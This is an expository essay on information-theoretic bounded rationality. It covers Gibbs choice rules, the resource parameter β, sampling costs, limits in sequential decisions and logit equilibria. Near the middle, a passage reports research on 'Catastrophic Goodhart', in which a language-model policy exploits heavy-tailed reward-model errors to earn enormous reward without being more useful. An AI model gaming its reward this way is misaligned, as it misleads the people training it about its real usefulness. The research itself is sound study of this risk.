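### More resources or higher stakes?

The Gibbs formula contains β and U only as a product. If we know someone's prior and observe their choices, the odds equation gives us β[U(x) − U(y)] for each pair of options, but more data of the same kind cannot separate β from the difference in utility. Odds of 4 to 1 from an even prior could mean a β of 1.39 and a utility difference of 1, or a β of 13.9 and a difference of 0.1.

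At β = 1 the commuter ignores the departure board. If a job interview makes being on time twice as valuable to her, she behaves exactly as she would at β = 2 and takes the bus on nearly half of the mornings when it is quicker. An observer who did not know about the interview would conclude that information had become easier for her to process. Similarly, someone who follows habit in a trivial decision may have ample resources but not care about the result.

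To separate the factors, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other constant. Ortega and Stocker varied the time limit and assumed each person's utilities stayed the same. This gave them the ratios between the values of β at different time limits, but not the absolute scale, which they set by convention, with β equal to 1 at a reference duration. Their assumption could fail if, for example, people care less about a puzzle they expect to run out of time on. Awarding points for correct answers fixes the utilities only if people value the points at face value. Lindig-León and colleagues considered the possibility that participants took more or less risk than the points warranted, or counted a near miss as better than a wild one. These alternatives changed how efficient the same choices appeared.

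The prior can also be confused with the other two. For a single decision seen at several time limits, we can add the same constant to every β and adjust the prior odds so that the predicted choices stay the same, which leaves even the zero point of β unknown. Ortega and Stocker avoid this by using one prior for all the puzzles. Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021) instead measured the prior separately in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*. In their game, two people moved robot handles to a target against a resistance that depended on both players' positions. The experimenters estimated each role's prior from where players went in the first trial of each block of 40. A model with these priors fitted the final choices significantly better than one with uniform priors. In a simpler analysis with only two actions per player, the fitted β was 2.14 for one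 role and 3.04 for the other. People in the second role may have had more capacity to spare for the task, or they may have minded the resistance more.

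## How much information does perfect choice take, and when is the best option out of reach?

The agent uses more information as long as each extra nat adds at least 1/β to expected utility. The total it uses is the divergence D(P‖Q), whose derivative with respect to β is β times the variance of utility under P, so the total never falls as β grows. With finitely many options, it also has a ceiling of log [1/Q(M)], where M is again the set of best options, even if β grows without bound. In the three-option example, the ceiling is 2.303 nats, the amount the agent needs to settle on A.

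| β | Price of a nat | Nats used | Information cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.931 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.382 | 0.138 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.041 | 0.102 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 2.294 | 0.057 |

The information cost peaks at just under 0.2 near β = 3.5. Beyond that the price drops faster than the amount grows.

Instead of penalising each nat of divergence, we can also cap the number of nats and have the agent maximise expected utility within that cap. Belavkin (2010) studies this version in *Optimal measures and Markov transition kernels*. If the cap is below the ceiling, the solution is the Gibbs distribution at the β that uses exactly that many nats. No other policy within the cap can have higher expected utility, because it would then have higher free energy at that β, and the Gibbs distribution maximises free energy there. A cap of 1 nat corresponds to β ≈ 5.6 and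 raises expected utility from 0.34 to 0.891. A second nat raises it to 0.987, and the last 0.303 nats bring it to 1.

Belavkin proves, for a wide class of information measures, that picking one option with certainty is strictly suboptimal while the information limit binds. For instance, always choosing B uses 1.204 nats for an expected utility of 0.8, while a Gibbs agent gets 0.922 from the same amount. Once the limit reaches 2.303 nats, it no longer binds, and the agent always chooses A. So with finitely many options, an agent with limited information can be perfectly rational using finite resources. If each nat instead subtracts a fixed positive amount from its utility, however small, the agent is never quite perfectly rational unless its prior rules out every worse option or all its options are equally good.

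### Counting draws

The divergence measures how far the choice probabilities move, but not what the agent does to move them. We can count the steps of rejection sampling, the procedure mentioned earlier for making Gibbs choices. At β = 5, it works as follows.

1. The agent draws an option from its prior: A with probability 0.1, B with 0.3 and C with 0.6.
2. It computes exp(5[U(x) − 1]), where 1 is the highest utility available. This is 1 for A, 0.368 for B and 0.0067 for C.
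3. It accepts the option with that probability and stops. Otherwise it discards the option and draws again.

A round ends in A with probability 0.1, in B with probability 0.110 and in C with probability 0.004, so it ends in a choice with probability 0.214. Dividing each of these probabilities by 0.214 gives the Gibbs probabilities from before. The expected number of draws is 1/0.214, or about 4.7. As β increases, the agent accepts B and C less often, and the expected number of draws rises to 7.1 at β = 10 and 9.5 at β = 20, approaching a limit of 1/Q(M) = 10.

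An unlucky agent may need many more. By a formula from Ortega and colleagues, 20 draws are enough for a 99% chance of at least one acceptance at β = 5, and 44 are enough in the limit. The draws are independent, so the agent can make them all at once and take any option it accepts.

The procedure requires the agent to know the highest utility available, though not which option has it. Ortega and colleagues call the figure used in step 2 an aspiration level, and they prove that the choice probabilities are correct if it is at least as high as the true maximum. Setting it higher than the maximum increases the number of draws. With an aspiration level of 1.2 instead of 1, the agent needs exp(0.2β) times as many, which is 2.7 times at β = 5 and 55 times at β = 20. If the level is too low, the limit itself changes. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.8 always accepts both A and B. As β grows,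 it approaches choosing B three times as often as A, with an average of only 2.5 draws and an expected utility of 0.85. Simon called this kind of choice satisficing, and increasing β further doesn't make the agent maximise.

For three options, sampling is a poor method, since an agent could evaluate all three and compare them. Ortega and colleagues have much larger sets in mind, and their simulation uses one million policies. They squared a million evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and randomly assigned the results to the policies as utilities. They used a uniform prior and recorded 300 choices at each value of β. The number of policies inspected rose roughly in proportion to β, while each further increase in search added less utility than the one before.

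Under the Gibbs formula, for utilities of this shape, the expected number of draws is close to 2β − 1 and expected utility is close to 1 − 1/β, until β becomes extremely large. At β = 50 the agent inspects only about 99 of a million policies and obtains an average utility of 0.98. Finding the single best policy takes far more draws, because the runner-up is worse by only about 0.000002. The agent picks the best policy half the time only at β ≈ 350,000, when it needs about 500,000 draws.

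### Draws, nats or joules?

Draws and nats are related by an identity that follows from the formula for Z:

log (expected draws) = D(P‖Q) + β[max U − expected utility]

At β = 5 in the three-option example, this is 1.540 = 0.931 + 0.609. The last term vanishes as β grows, so in the limit the information used is the logarithm of the expected number of draws. But the logarithm understates how hard a large search is. Finding the one best option among a million equally likely ones takes 13.8 nats, and finding it among a trillion takes only twice as many, 27.6, although an agent that can only draw at random needs a million times as many draws on average.

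Energy, like the number of draws, is a measure that depends on the mechanism, because each device has its own rate of conversion between bits and joules. Ortega and Braun appeal to Landauer's principle, a correspondence between units of information and units of energy. For their gas molecule in a box, each nat takes work equal to kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin that is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the 2.303 nats for choosing A take about 10⁻²⁰ joules. Ortega and Braun add that one can also store a bit in a coin, a door or the direction a train faces. Setting any of these to a given state fixes the same number of bits as the molecule does, but turning a train around takes far more energy.

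The right measure therefore depends on how the agent searches. For an unstructured collection, the right measure is the number of draws. Nats fit better when the agent can discard half of the remaining options with each question, as in a sorted list. By all three measures, perfect choice takes finite resources when there are finitely many options and the prior includes a best one.

### A continuum of options

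If we increase the number of policies from a million to a billion and keep the shape of the utilities the same, the agent still needs about 99 draws at β = 50, but the limit as β grows rises from a million draws to a billion. If there is a policy for every number between 0 and 1, there is no smallest difference between options, and the number of draws increases with β without limit.

In a smoother case, the prior is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the utility is U(x) = 1 − (x − ½)². The Gibbs distribution is then very nearly a bell curve around ½, with a standard deviation of 1/√(2β).

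| β | Standard deviation | Expected utility | Nats used | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.995 | 1.23 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.99995 | 3.53 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00071 | 0.9999995 | 5.84 | 564 |

Each hundredfold increase in β makes the choice ten times as precise and takes another log 10 nats of information, or one decimal digit. Choosing exactly ½ would require infinitely many correct digits.

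In d dimensions, the width of the bell curve shrinks in proportion to 1/√β in every direction. Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, traces this rate to earlier work by Chii-Ruey Hwang and Krishna Athreya. It holds when the peak curves downwards in every direction. The volume in which the agent's choices mostly fall is then proportional to β^(−d/2), so if the prior has a positive, continuous density at the peak, the information grows like

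D(P‖Q) ≈ (d/2) log β + constant

where the constant depends on the curvature and on the prior density at the peak. Here perfect choice does require infinite information, and at every finite β the policy of always choosing the best option has a free energy of minus infinity. Yet the Gibbs agent's own information cost is only about (d/2)(log β)/β, which tends to zero. Its expected utility and its certainty equivalent both approach the maximum.

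Bras extends the theory to flatter peaks, which give the agent less reason to be precise. If utility falls off as the fourth power of the distance from the best option, the width shrinks only as β^(−1/4), and in one dimension the information grows like (1/4) log β. When finitely many options tie for best, the agent divides its choices among them according to prior probability alone. The shape of the peaks also matters if utility is smooth. Hwang showed that, under a uniform prior, each of several equally high peaks gets a share proportional to the inverse square root of the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives. In one dimension, a peak with four times the curvature of its rival gets one third of the choices, because it has half as many nearly optimal options around it.

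Belavkin constructs a problem in which any rule that fixes one response to each situation either has an expected utility of minus infinity or conveys infinite information. A rule that randomises can keep both finite.

### A best option with prior probability zero

The smooth peak causes no problem because options close to the best one are nearly as good. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this is not true. The options are again the numbers from 0 to 1 with a uniform prior, but the utility is 1 at exactly ½ and 0 everywhere else. A single point has prior probability zero, so it adds nothing to Z, which equals 1 at every β. The choice distribution therefore stays equal to the prior, and the agent uses no information. Its expected utility is 0 however large β becomes, while a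 perfectly rational agent chooses ½ and gets 1.

Jhaveri and colleagues prove in general that, as the penalty per unit of information falls to zero, the values rise to a limit in which the essential supremum of utility replaces the maximum. The essential supremum is the lowest level that utility has zero prior probability of exceeding, which is 0 in the example. They call the prior policy the "reference" and call a policy "reference-optimal" if it achieves at least this limiting value. Such a policy is also optimal in the ordinary sense if the options are discrete and each has positive prior probability. On a continuum, it is optimal in the ordinary sense if utility is continuous and every neighbourhood of a best option has positive prior probability.

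An agent could avoid this failure by giving ½ a small prior probability. With a probability of 0.001, it would need about 6.9 nats in the limit. But it would have to know in advance which point to favour. No prior can give every point in the interval a positive probability, because for each n at most n points can have a probability above 1/n, so only countably many can have a positive one. For every prior on the interval, there is therefore a utility function that rewards only a point with zero probability, so the agent gets nothing. Countable sets don't have this problem, because a single prior can give every option a positive probability.

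How much this matters depends on whether isolated rewards are realistic. If the reward covers an interval of width w, however narrow, perfect choice takes log(1/w) nats, which is 13.8 for a width of one millionth, and the agent gets the full reward in the limit. It gets nothing only when the width is exactly zero, and no agent with limited precision could reliably hit such a target.

The agent's expected utility can converge to the maximum even when no optimal policy has a finite divergence from the prior, as happens with the smooth peak. Jhaveri and colleagues assume for some of their results that at least one optimal policy has a finite divergence. They remark that without this assumption, the problem with an information cost has no meaningful relationship to the problem without one, which is too strong as far as utility is concerned.

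### No best option

Let the options be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with U(n) = 1 − 1/n and prior Q(n) = 2^(−n). Every option has positive prior probability, but none is best, because n + 1 is always better than n. The perfectly rational agent has nothing to choose. The bounded agent does, at every β:

P(n) ∝ 2^(−n) exp(−β/n)

The first factor favours small numbers and the second favours large ones. Their product is largest near n = √(β/log 2), which is about 12 at β = 100 and 120 at β = 10,000.

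As β increases, expected utility is about 1 − 0.83/√β and the certainty equivalent about 1 − 1.67/√β, so both tend to 1, the value of a perfect choice, although no number has that utility. The odds of choosing the larger of any two numbers over the smaller grow without bound, so the probability of each number tends to 0. Since the probabilities add up to 1 at every β but their limits add up to 0, the choice distribution does not converge to a probability distribution over the numbers.

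The information the agent uses also grows without bound, roughly as √(β log 2), which is much faster than the logarithmic growth for a smooth peak. At β = 10,000 the agent uses about 80 nats to reach an expected utility of 0.992. Finding its choice by rejection sampling with an aspiration level of 1 would take about 10⁷¹ draws.

This failure cannot occur if an option with positive prior probability has the maximum utility. We could also add an option "infinity" with utility 1 and count large numbers as close to it. The agent's choices would then converge to infinity, even though its prior probability is zero, because the numbers near it have positive probability and are almost as good. The choices did not converge to the lone reward at ½ because it had no such neighbours.

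### Utility with heavy tails

In both examples the Gibbs formula defined a choice for every β. Suppose instead that the prior is proportional to n^(−3) and U(n) = n. An agent that follows this prior has an expected utility of about 1.37. But Z is proportional to the sum of exp(βn)/n³, which is infinite for every positive β because the exponential outgrows any power of n. So there is no Gibbs distribution, and the free energy has no maximum.

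The reason is that the prior does not make very large utilities improbable enough. Suppose the agent follows its prior 99.9% of the time and otherwise chooses one million. This raises its expected utility by about 1,000 and uses 0.034 nats of information. If it instead chooses one trillion once in a million decisions, it gains about a million and uses only 0.00007 nats. The agent can continue this way to gain arbitrarily large utility from arbitrarily little information. So the limit at zero resources fails as well. At β = 0 the agent follows its prior, but at any positive β, however small, the free energy is unbounded.

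Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens for every heavy-tailed prior distribution of utility. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), goes to infinity for every positive t. They also show that if the tails are light, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded gain in expected utility, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that when the tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve, the gain is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to the divergence to this bound.

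Light tails in this sense are enough for the limit at zero resources to hold, but they don't guarantee that β can grow indefinitely. With U(n) = n and a prior of 2^(−n), expected utility rises from 2 at β = 0 to 11 at β = 0.6 and 318 at β = 0.69. At β = log 2, about 0.693, Z becomes infinite. Z is finite at every β only if the tail shrinks faster than every exponential, as a bell curve's does, or utility has an upper bound. A best option can exist only if utility is bounded above, and even then utility may never reach its least upper bound, as with U(n) = 1 − 1/n.

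Kwa and colleagues point out that a finite distribution can still be heavy-tailed in effect, even though its utility is bounded. If we stop the numbers in the example at one million, every result for finite sets applies. Yet at β = 0.00004, where each nat of information subtracts 25,000 units of utility, the agent's expected utility is above 950,000. The agent follows its prior only at values of β even closer to zero.

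Kwa and colleagues study language models, which developers often train to maximise a learned reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. If the errors in the reward have heavy tails, some policies earn an enormous reward while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, although one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high reward. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain only a little reward, less than 0.03, for a large divergence of 13.35 nats.

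### Conditions that exclude all three failures

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026), a paper on training robot controllers under safety constraints, gives one set of sufficient conditions in its appendix. The conditions are that the set of options is compact (for points in space, closed and bounded), that utility is continuous, and that every neighbourhood of the set of best options has positive prior probability. Continuity excludes the isolated reward at ½. A continuous function on a compact set also has an upper bound and attains it, which excludes the missing maximum and the heavy tail.

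Li and colleagues use a uniform prior, but the argument works for any prior that meets the last condition. Take a shortfall η. Options that fall short of the maximum by more than η have a total weight of at most exp(β[max U − η]) in the Gibbs formula. Options within η/2 of the maximum have a total weight of at least their prior probability times exp(β[max U − η/2]). Dividing one by the other gives

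P(U < max U − η) ≤ exp(−βη/2) / Q(U ≥ max U − η/2)

This bound resembles the one for finitely many options, but it uses the prior probability of the nearly best options instead of the prior probability of the best one. For the smooth peak at ½, with η = 0.01 and β = 1,000, the bound is 4.8%. The true probability is below one in 100,000, so the bound is loose, but it is enough to prove convergence.

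Convergence does not require compactness. Bras considers options that fill all of d-dimensional space. There, the Gibbs choice converges to a unique best option if utility is continuous and falls to minus infinity in every direction, and the total weight is finite at some β. An agent with an unbounded set of options can therefore approach a perfect choice, as long as the distant ones are bad enough.

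## Does the limit survive when decisions are made in sequence?

In a plan, the value of the first move depends on what the agent will do afterwards. A bounded agent can't count on making the best choice later, and it will have to deliberate again at every step. Both facts lower the value of moves that lead to difficult choices.

### Trees in which every node has its own β

Ortega and colleagues extend the free energy to decision trees. At each node s, either the agent or its environment settles which branch x comes next. The branch has a prior probability Q(x|s) and a reward R(x|s), and the node has its own resource parameter β(s). Working backwards from the ends of the tree, we get the certainty equivalent of each node:

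F(s) = (1/β(s)) log Σₓ Q(x|s) exp(β(s)[R(x|s) + F(sx)])

Here sx is the node that branch x leads to. The branch probabilities follow the same Gibbs formula as in a single decision, except that the utility of branch x is R(x|s) + F(sx), which includes the certainty equivalent of everything after the branch.

As in a single decision, F(s) at each node tends to the value of the best branch as β(s) goes to infinity, and to the prior average of the branches as β(s) goes to zero. As β(s) goes to minus infinity, F(s) tends to the value of the worst branch. The same recursion therefore gives two classical planning rules. Expectimax, for an agent that faces chance events, takes the maximum at the agent's nodes and the expectation at the others. Minimax, for an agent that faces an opponent, takes the maximum at the agent's nodes and the minimum at the opponent's.

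Suppose an agent with a very large β can choose between a certain 0.4 and a fair coin flip that yields 1 or 0. If the coin's node has β = 0, the flip is worth 0.5 and the agent prefers it, as in Expectimax. As the node's β decreases, the value of the flip falls gradually. The agent switches to the certain 0.4 at about β = −0.8, and at β = −2 the flip is worth 0.283. Its value approaches 0 as β goes to minus infinity, where the agent's choice is the same as in Minimax.

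For a finite tree, we can take these limits in any order, or all together, and get the same certainty equivalents. If the values of a node's branches change by at most ε, its certainty equivalent also changes by at most ε. Errors from later nodes therefore add up on the way back to the root without being amplified.

### What a negative β means

At a node with negative β, the probabilities shift from the prior towards outcomes that are bad for the agent. The certainty equivalent is the smallest value that any distribution P can give to

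Σₓ P(x)U(x) + (1/|β|) D(P‖Q)

A negative β describes an opponent that tries to lower the agent's utility but incurs a penalty of 1/|β| for every nat by which it changes the default probabilities. The opponent can hardly interfere when β is close to zero, and its control over the outcome becomes complete as β goes to minus infinity.

A negative β need not represent a real opponent. Ortega and colleagues also use it for an agent that distrusts its own probabilities, and they apply it to a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. A person bets on drawing a black ball from one of two boxes, each holding 100 balls that are either black or white. One box has 50 of each colour, and the bettor doesn't know the mix in the other. Most people bet on the known box, and they still do if white becomes the winning colour. No single set of probabilities for the unknown mix explains both preferences. A negative β at the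 node that settles the mix explains them, because it shifts the probabilities against whichever colour wins. Suppose the bettor chooses a box before the mix is settled, with a prize worth 1, a uniform prior over the 101 possible mixes and β = −5. The unknown box is then worth 0.32 with either winning colour, and the known box is worth 0.5.

One cannot infer the sign of β from the observed probabilities and the certainty equivalent alone. The coin with β = −2 and payoffs of 1 and 0 comes up 1 about 12% of the time and has a certainty equivalent of 0.283. A coin with β = +2 and payoffs of −0.434 and 0.566 in place of 1 and 0 has the same probabilities and the same certainty equivalent. Ortega and colleagues point out that one can turn a Minimax problem into an equivalent one in which the agent picks a harmful action and hopes that the environment will save it. One therefore has to know the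 payoffs independently to tell whether an environment is hostile.

A different adversary appears when we rewrite the agent's own decision, with its positive β. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove that maximising free energy is equivalent to a game. The agent picks its choice probabilities, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts an amount C(x) from the payoff of each option. Larger deductions carry an exponentially growing penalty, and the adversary's best reply is, up to a constant,

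C(x) = (1/β) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The adversary therefore takes most from the options whose probability the agent has raised most. If the agent plays its Gibbs distribution, all options are worth the same after the deductions. In the three-option example at β = 5, the adversary takes 0.308 from A and 0.108 from B and adds 0.692 to C, so every option is worth 0.692, the certainty equivalent. Ortega and Lee conclude that the agent randomises to protect itself. As β grows, the deduction from A shrinks to zero, and the agent no longer needs this protection.

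### Markov decision processes

Many problems have no last step. At each step of a Markov decision process, the agent is in one of several states, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Each step multiplies the weight of later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1, which keeps the total finite. A policy gives the probabilities of the actions in each state. The bounded agent subtracts from each reward (1/β) times the divergence of its policy from its prior policy in the current state, so this penalty is discounted in the same way.

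The general bound on the loss comes from the same argument as for a single decision. Let c be the discounted total of nats used by the optimal policy that needs fewest. The bounded agent's total discounted reward is then at most c/β below the maximum. Until recently this was the standard estimate. Müller and Cayci prove that for large β the loss is at most a constant times

β^c · exp(−βΔ)

where Δ is the least that the agent can lose, in total discounted reward, by taking one suboptimal action and acting optimally afterwards. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponential and a factor of β^(−γc) in place of β^c. (The lower bound as they state it is zero if some state has only optimal actions, but their argument needs just one state with a suboptimal action.) The exponential rate is therefore the true one, and only the power of β remains uncertain.

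The proof follows the agent's policy as β increases. For a single decision, the logarithm of an option's probability changes at a rate equal to the option's utility minus the current average. In a Markov decision process, the utility of an action becomes the reward from taking it and then following the current policy, and the average becomes the reward from following the current policy throughout. The c/β bound implies that this rate exceeds its final value by at most about c/β. For a suboptimal action, the final value is −Δ or lower, so adding up the rates as β increases gives −βΔ + c log β, the logarithm of the bound on the action's probability.

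These results require finitely many states and actions. The prior must give every action positive probability in every state, and the process must be able to reach every state under any policy that does the same. Even then, the power of β in the bound can delay the exponential decay. With c = 10 and Δ = 0.2, the factor β^c outweighs exp(−βΔ) until β is about 280. The loss itself may fall sooner than the bound does.

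The limit also holds only for a plan whose length we fix in advance. Suppose the agent faces the three-option decision 100 times in a row, without discounting. At β = 20 it picks A with probability 0.948 on each decision, so the chance that it picks A all 100 times is about 0.5%. At β = 40 that chance is about 90%. For any plan of fixed length, the chance of picking A every time tends to 1 as β grows, but at any fixed β it tends to 0 as the plan gets longer. To keep that chance steady, β must rise by about 11.5 for every tenfold increase in length.

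### Which optimal policy the agent approaches

When several options tie for best in a single decision, the bounded agent's choice distribution approaches the prior restricted to those options. Müller and Cayci show that in a Markov decision process, the agent's policy approaches the optimal policy with the smallest total divergence from the prior, where each state's divergence is weighted by how often that policy visits it, with later visits discounted. The agent can therefore save information by avoiding states where acting optimally takes many nats.

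A tree with two steps, a uniform prior and no discounting shows the effect. The agent first chooses a or b, then one of three continuations. After a, all three continuations yield 1. After b, one yields 1 and the other two yield 0. A perfectly rational agent is indifferent between a and b because it can get 1 either way.

For the bounded agent, a is worth exactly 1 at every β, since there is nothing to deliberate about afterwards. The value of b is

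F(b) = (1/β) log [(exp(β) + 2)/3]

which is less than 1. Putting both values into the Gibbs formula for the first move gives

P(a)/P(b) = exp(β[1 − F(b)]) = 3/(1 + 2 exp(−β))

As β grows, the odds of choosing a over b tend to 3, so the probabilities of choosing a and b tend to 3/4 and 1/4. The difference in value between the two moves is about (log 3)/β, which shrinks to zero, but the Gibbs formula multiplies this difference by β, so the log odds tend to log 3.

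We can check the result by counting. The tree has six paths, each with a prior probability of 1/6. Four of them earn 1, three through a and one through b. Restricting the prior to these four paths gives a a probability of 3/4 and b a probability of 1/4. This policy requires 0.405 nats in total. An agent that chose a or b with equal probability and then continued optimally would need 0.549.

More generally, the limiting odds between two optimal actions are their prior odds multiplied by exp(h), where h is how many more nats of information are needed after the second action than after the first, with later information discounted if the process is discounted. In the tree, h is log 3 for a compared with b, because finding the one good continuation after b takes log 3 nats.

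### A different way of taking the limit

Jhaveri and colleagues use two temperatures, which correspond to two resource parameters in the notation here. The agent evaluates each action with a parameter β′, then chooses among them with a smaller parameter β. Both grow without bound, but β′ grows so much faster that β/β′ goes to zero. They call this the "temperature decoupling gambit", after the chess opening in which a player gives up material for a better position. Here, the sacrifice is that the resulting policy does not maximise the free energy at β.

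In the two-step tree the odds for the first move become

P(a)/P(b) = [3/(1 + 2 exp(−β′))]^(β/β′)

The bracket tends to 3 and the exponent to 0, so the odds tend to 1. The agent now chooses a and b with probability 1/2 each. The table uses β′ = β², one of the schedules that Jhaveri and colleagues suggest.

| β | P(a) with one parameter | P(a) with β′ = β² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.702 | 0.630 |
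| 5 | 0.747 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.527 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.503 |

Other schedules give different limiting policies. If β/β′ tends to a constant r, the odds of a over b tend to 3^r, which is about 1.7 for r = ½ and 9 for r = 2. If β grows faster than β′, the agent ends up always choosing a. All of these policies earn 1 in the limit, so every schedule leads to an optimal policy. Maximising expected utility doesn't determine the choice between a and b, which depends instead on how valuation and choice improve relative to each other.

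For finite problems, Jhaveri and colleagues prove that their scheme always leads to a policy that restricts the prior to the optimal actions in each state. With a uniform prior, the agent chooses evenly among the optimal actions in every state. They value this policy because it is the most diverse optimal one. The ordinary limit gives up some of that diversity in one state to stay closer to the prior in later states.

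One reason to prefer the ordinary limit is that its policies maximise free energy at every β on the way. In the tree, they also make fewer mistakes that lower their earnings, because they go through b less often. At β = 2 the ordinary agent earns 0.937 on average and the decoupled one earns 0.921. The ordinary limit also doesn't depend on how we divide the plan into steps. If we describe the tree as one decision among six complete paths, the ordinary agent still chooses a path through a three times in four. The decoupled agent's probability of doing so would rise from 1/2 to 3/4, since a single decision has no later values for β′ to affect. However, the ordinary agent's preference for a comes entirely from a future information cost that is zero in the limit. Someone who wants the ideal agent to disregard such costs has a reason to prefer the decoupled scheme.

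Jhaveri and colleagues compared the two limits in a process with three states, two actions, an even prior and γ = 0.9. In one state where both actions were optimal, the ordinary policy appeared to collapse onto one of them, while the decoupled policy gave each a probability of one half. The collapse cannot be complete, because with these settings one action can save at most 9 log 2 nats over the other, which keeps the exact limiting odds to at most 512 to 1.

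The choice among optimal policies can matter to someone who cares about more than the average. In another of their examples, with γ = ½, one optimal action gives 2 for certain, and another gives 4 or nothing at even odds. The ordinary limit was also hard to compute in this example. At temperatures down to 10⁻⁹, 64-bit and 32-bit calculations gave different distributions of the total reward, though both belonged to optimal policies. The odds between tied actions depend on value differences about as small as the temperature, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The decoupled scheme came close to the predicted distribution at both precisions.

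### Continuous problems

When states or actions form a continuum, Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the values still converge as β grows, but only to the best that the prior allows, which excludes isolated rewards with prior probability zero. As far as they knew when they published in 2025, whether the ordinary policies converge was still an open question. It is difficult because the overall frequencies with which the agent visits states and takes actions may converge even if the action probabilities in each state do not.

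Their own scheme converges with continuous actions, but they have to assume that in every state and at every temperature, the best actions have a prior probability above some fixed positive level. They also give no convergence rate, so the theorem doesn't show how large β must be for a given accuracy.

That assumption excludes even the earlier decision with a smooth peak at ½. Suppose that move a earns 1 at once, while move b leads to that decision, which can also earn 1. With one resource parameter and an even prior on the first move, the odds of a over b are about √(β/π), or 56 to 1 at β = 10,000. These odds grow without bound as β increases, so in the limit the ordinary agent always chooses a, even though b is just as good. This could not happen in a finite problem, because the information that b requires would be bounded.

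Decoupling with β′ = β² brings the odds back to even here, so the assumption is sufficient but not necessary. But it is not enough for β′ to grow only slightly faster than β. The logarithm of the odds is about (β/2β′) log(β′/π), which still goes to infinity when β′ = β√(log β).

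## What happens when several such agents meet?

In a game, the utility of an option depends on what the other players do. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, where each player's choice probabilities maximise their expected utility, given the other players' probabilities. *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme's (2002) survey of the field, gives the standard argument for it. Suppose a theory specifies how a rational player behaves in each player's position. Unless the specified choices form a Nash equilibrium, some player who knows the theory would gain by deviating from it.

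For bounded players, the Gibbs formula takes the place of maximisation. In a logit equilibrium, each player i chooses option x with probability

Pᵢ(x) = Qᵢ(x) exp(βUᵢ(x)) / Zᵢ

where Uᵢ(x) is the expected utility of x, given how the others choose. Since everyone's probabilities depend on everyone else's, all these equations have to hold at once. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced this kind of equilibrium, with uniform priors, and proved that it exists. Their players make random errors in comparing utilities, but the formula is the same.

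At β = 0 every player follows their prior, so with uniform priors everyone randomises uniformly. If the priors exclude no option, and the choice probabilities converge along a sequence of logit equilibria in which β grows without bound, then the limit is a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose that in the limit option y is worse than x for some player by an amount Δ. Then y is worse by at least Δ/2 from some point in the sequence on, so the probability of choosing y tends to zero, as in a single decision. In the limit, players therefore choose only best replies to one another.

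Some Nash equilibria require players to randomise in particular proportions. Suppose Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann gets 3 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails and otherwise nothing, while Ben gets 1 if the coins differ and otherwise nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, Ann shows heads half the time and Ben a quarter of the time, which makes Ben's two options equally good. At a finite β, Ann shows heads slightly more than half the time, so tails is better for Ben by about (log 3)/β. The Gibbs formula multiplies this advantage by β and exponentiates the result, so Ben's odds of showing tails are about 3 to 1. A lone agent with an even prior would instead split its choices equally between two exactly tied options. At β = 20, Ann shows heads with probability 0.527 and Ben with probability 0.251.

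### Which equilibrium the path from zero reaches

Many games have several Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that for almost all games, we can select one by starting at the logit equilibrium for β = 0 and following it continuously as β grows.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. Matching on A pays both of them 2, matching on B pays both 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. If the other player chooses A with probability p, then A is worth 2p and B is worth 1 − p. With uniform priors, the two players' probabilities are equal in every logit equilibrium and satisfy

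p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3p − 1)))

| β | p on the path from ½ | Other solutions for p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 0.804 | none |
| 2 | 0.980 | none |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.024 and 0.235 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.00005 and 0.306 |

The path from ½ leads to A. Two more solutions appear at about β = 3.1. As β grows, the lower one tends to 0, where both players choose B, and the upper one tends to ⅓, the Nash equilibrium in which both randomise. All three Nash equilibria are therefore limits of logit equilibria, and only the requirement to start from β = 0 selects A. That requirement makes sense for players whose resources grow gradually and who keep adjusting to each other. Two players who already had β = 10 and were used to meeting at B would have no reason to switch.

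The path starts at the prior, so the players' habits can change where it ends. At a small positive β, the players shift towards whichever option is better against the prior. If both habitually choose A less than a third of the time, B is the better option and the path leads to B.

Uniform priors don't guarantee a good result either. Suppose A gives a player 4 if the other player also chooses A and nothing otherwise, while B always gives 3. Both players choosing A is a Nash equilibrium and the best result for both. But A gives only 2 on average against a player who randomises evenly, so the path leads to B and both players get 3. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out more generally which Nash equilibrium the path reaches in two-player coordination games with two options.

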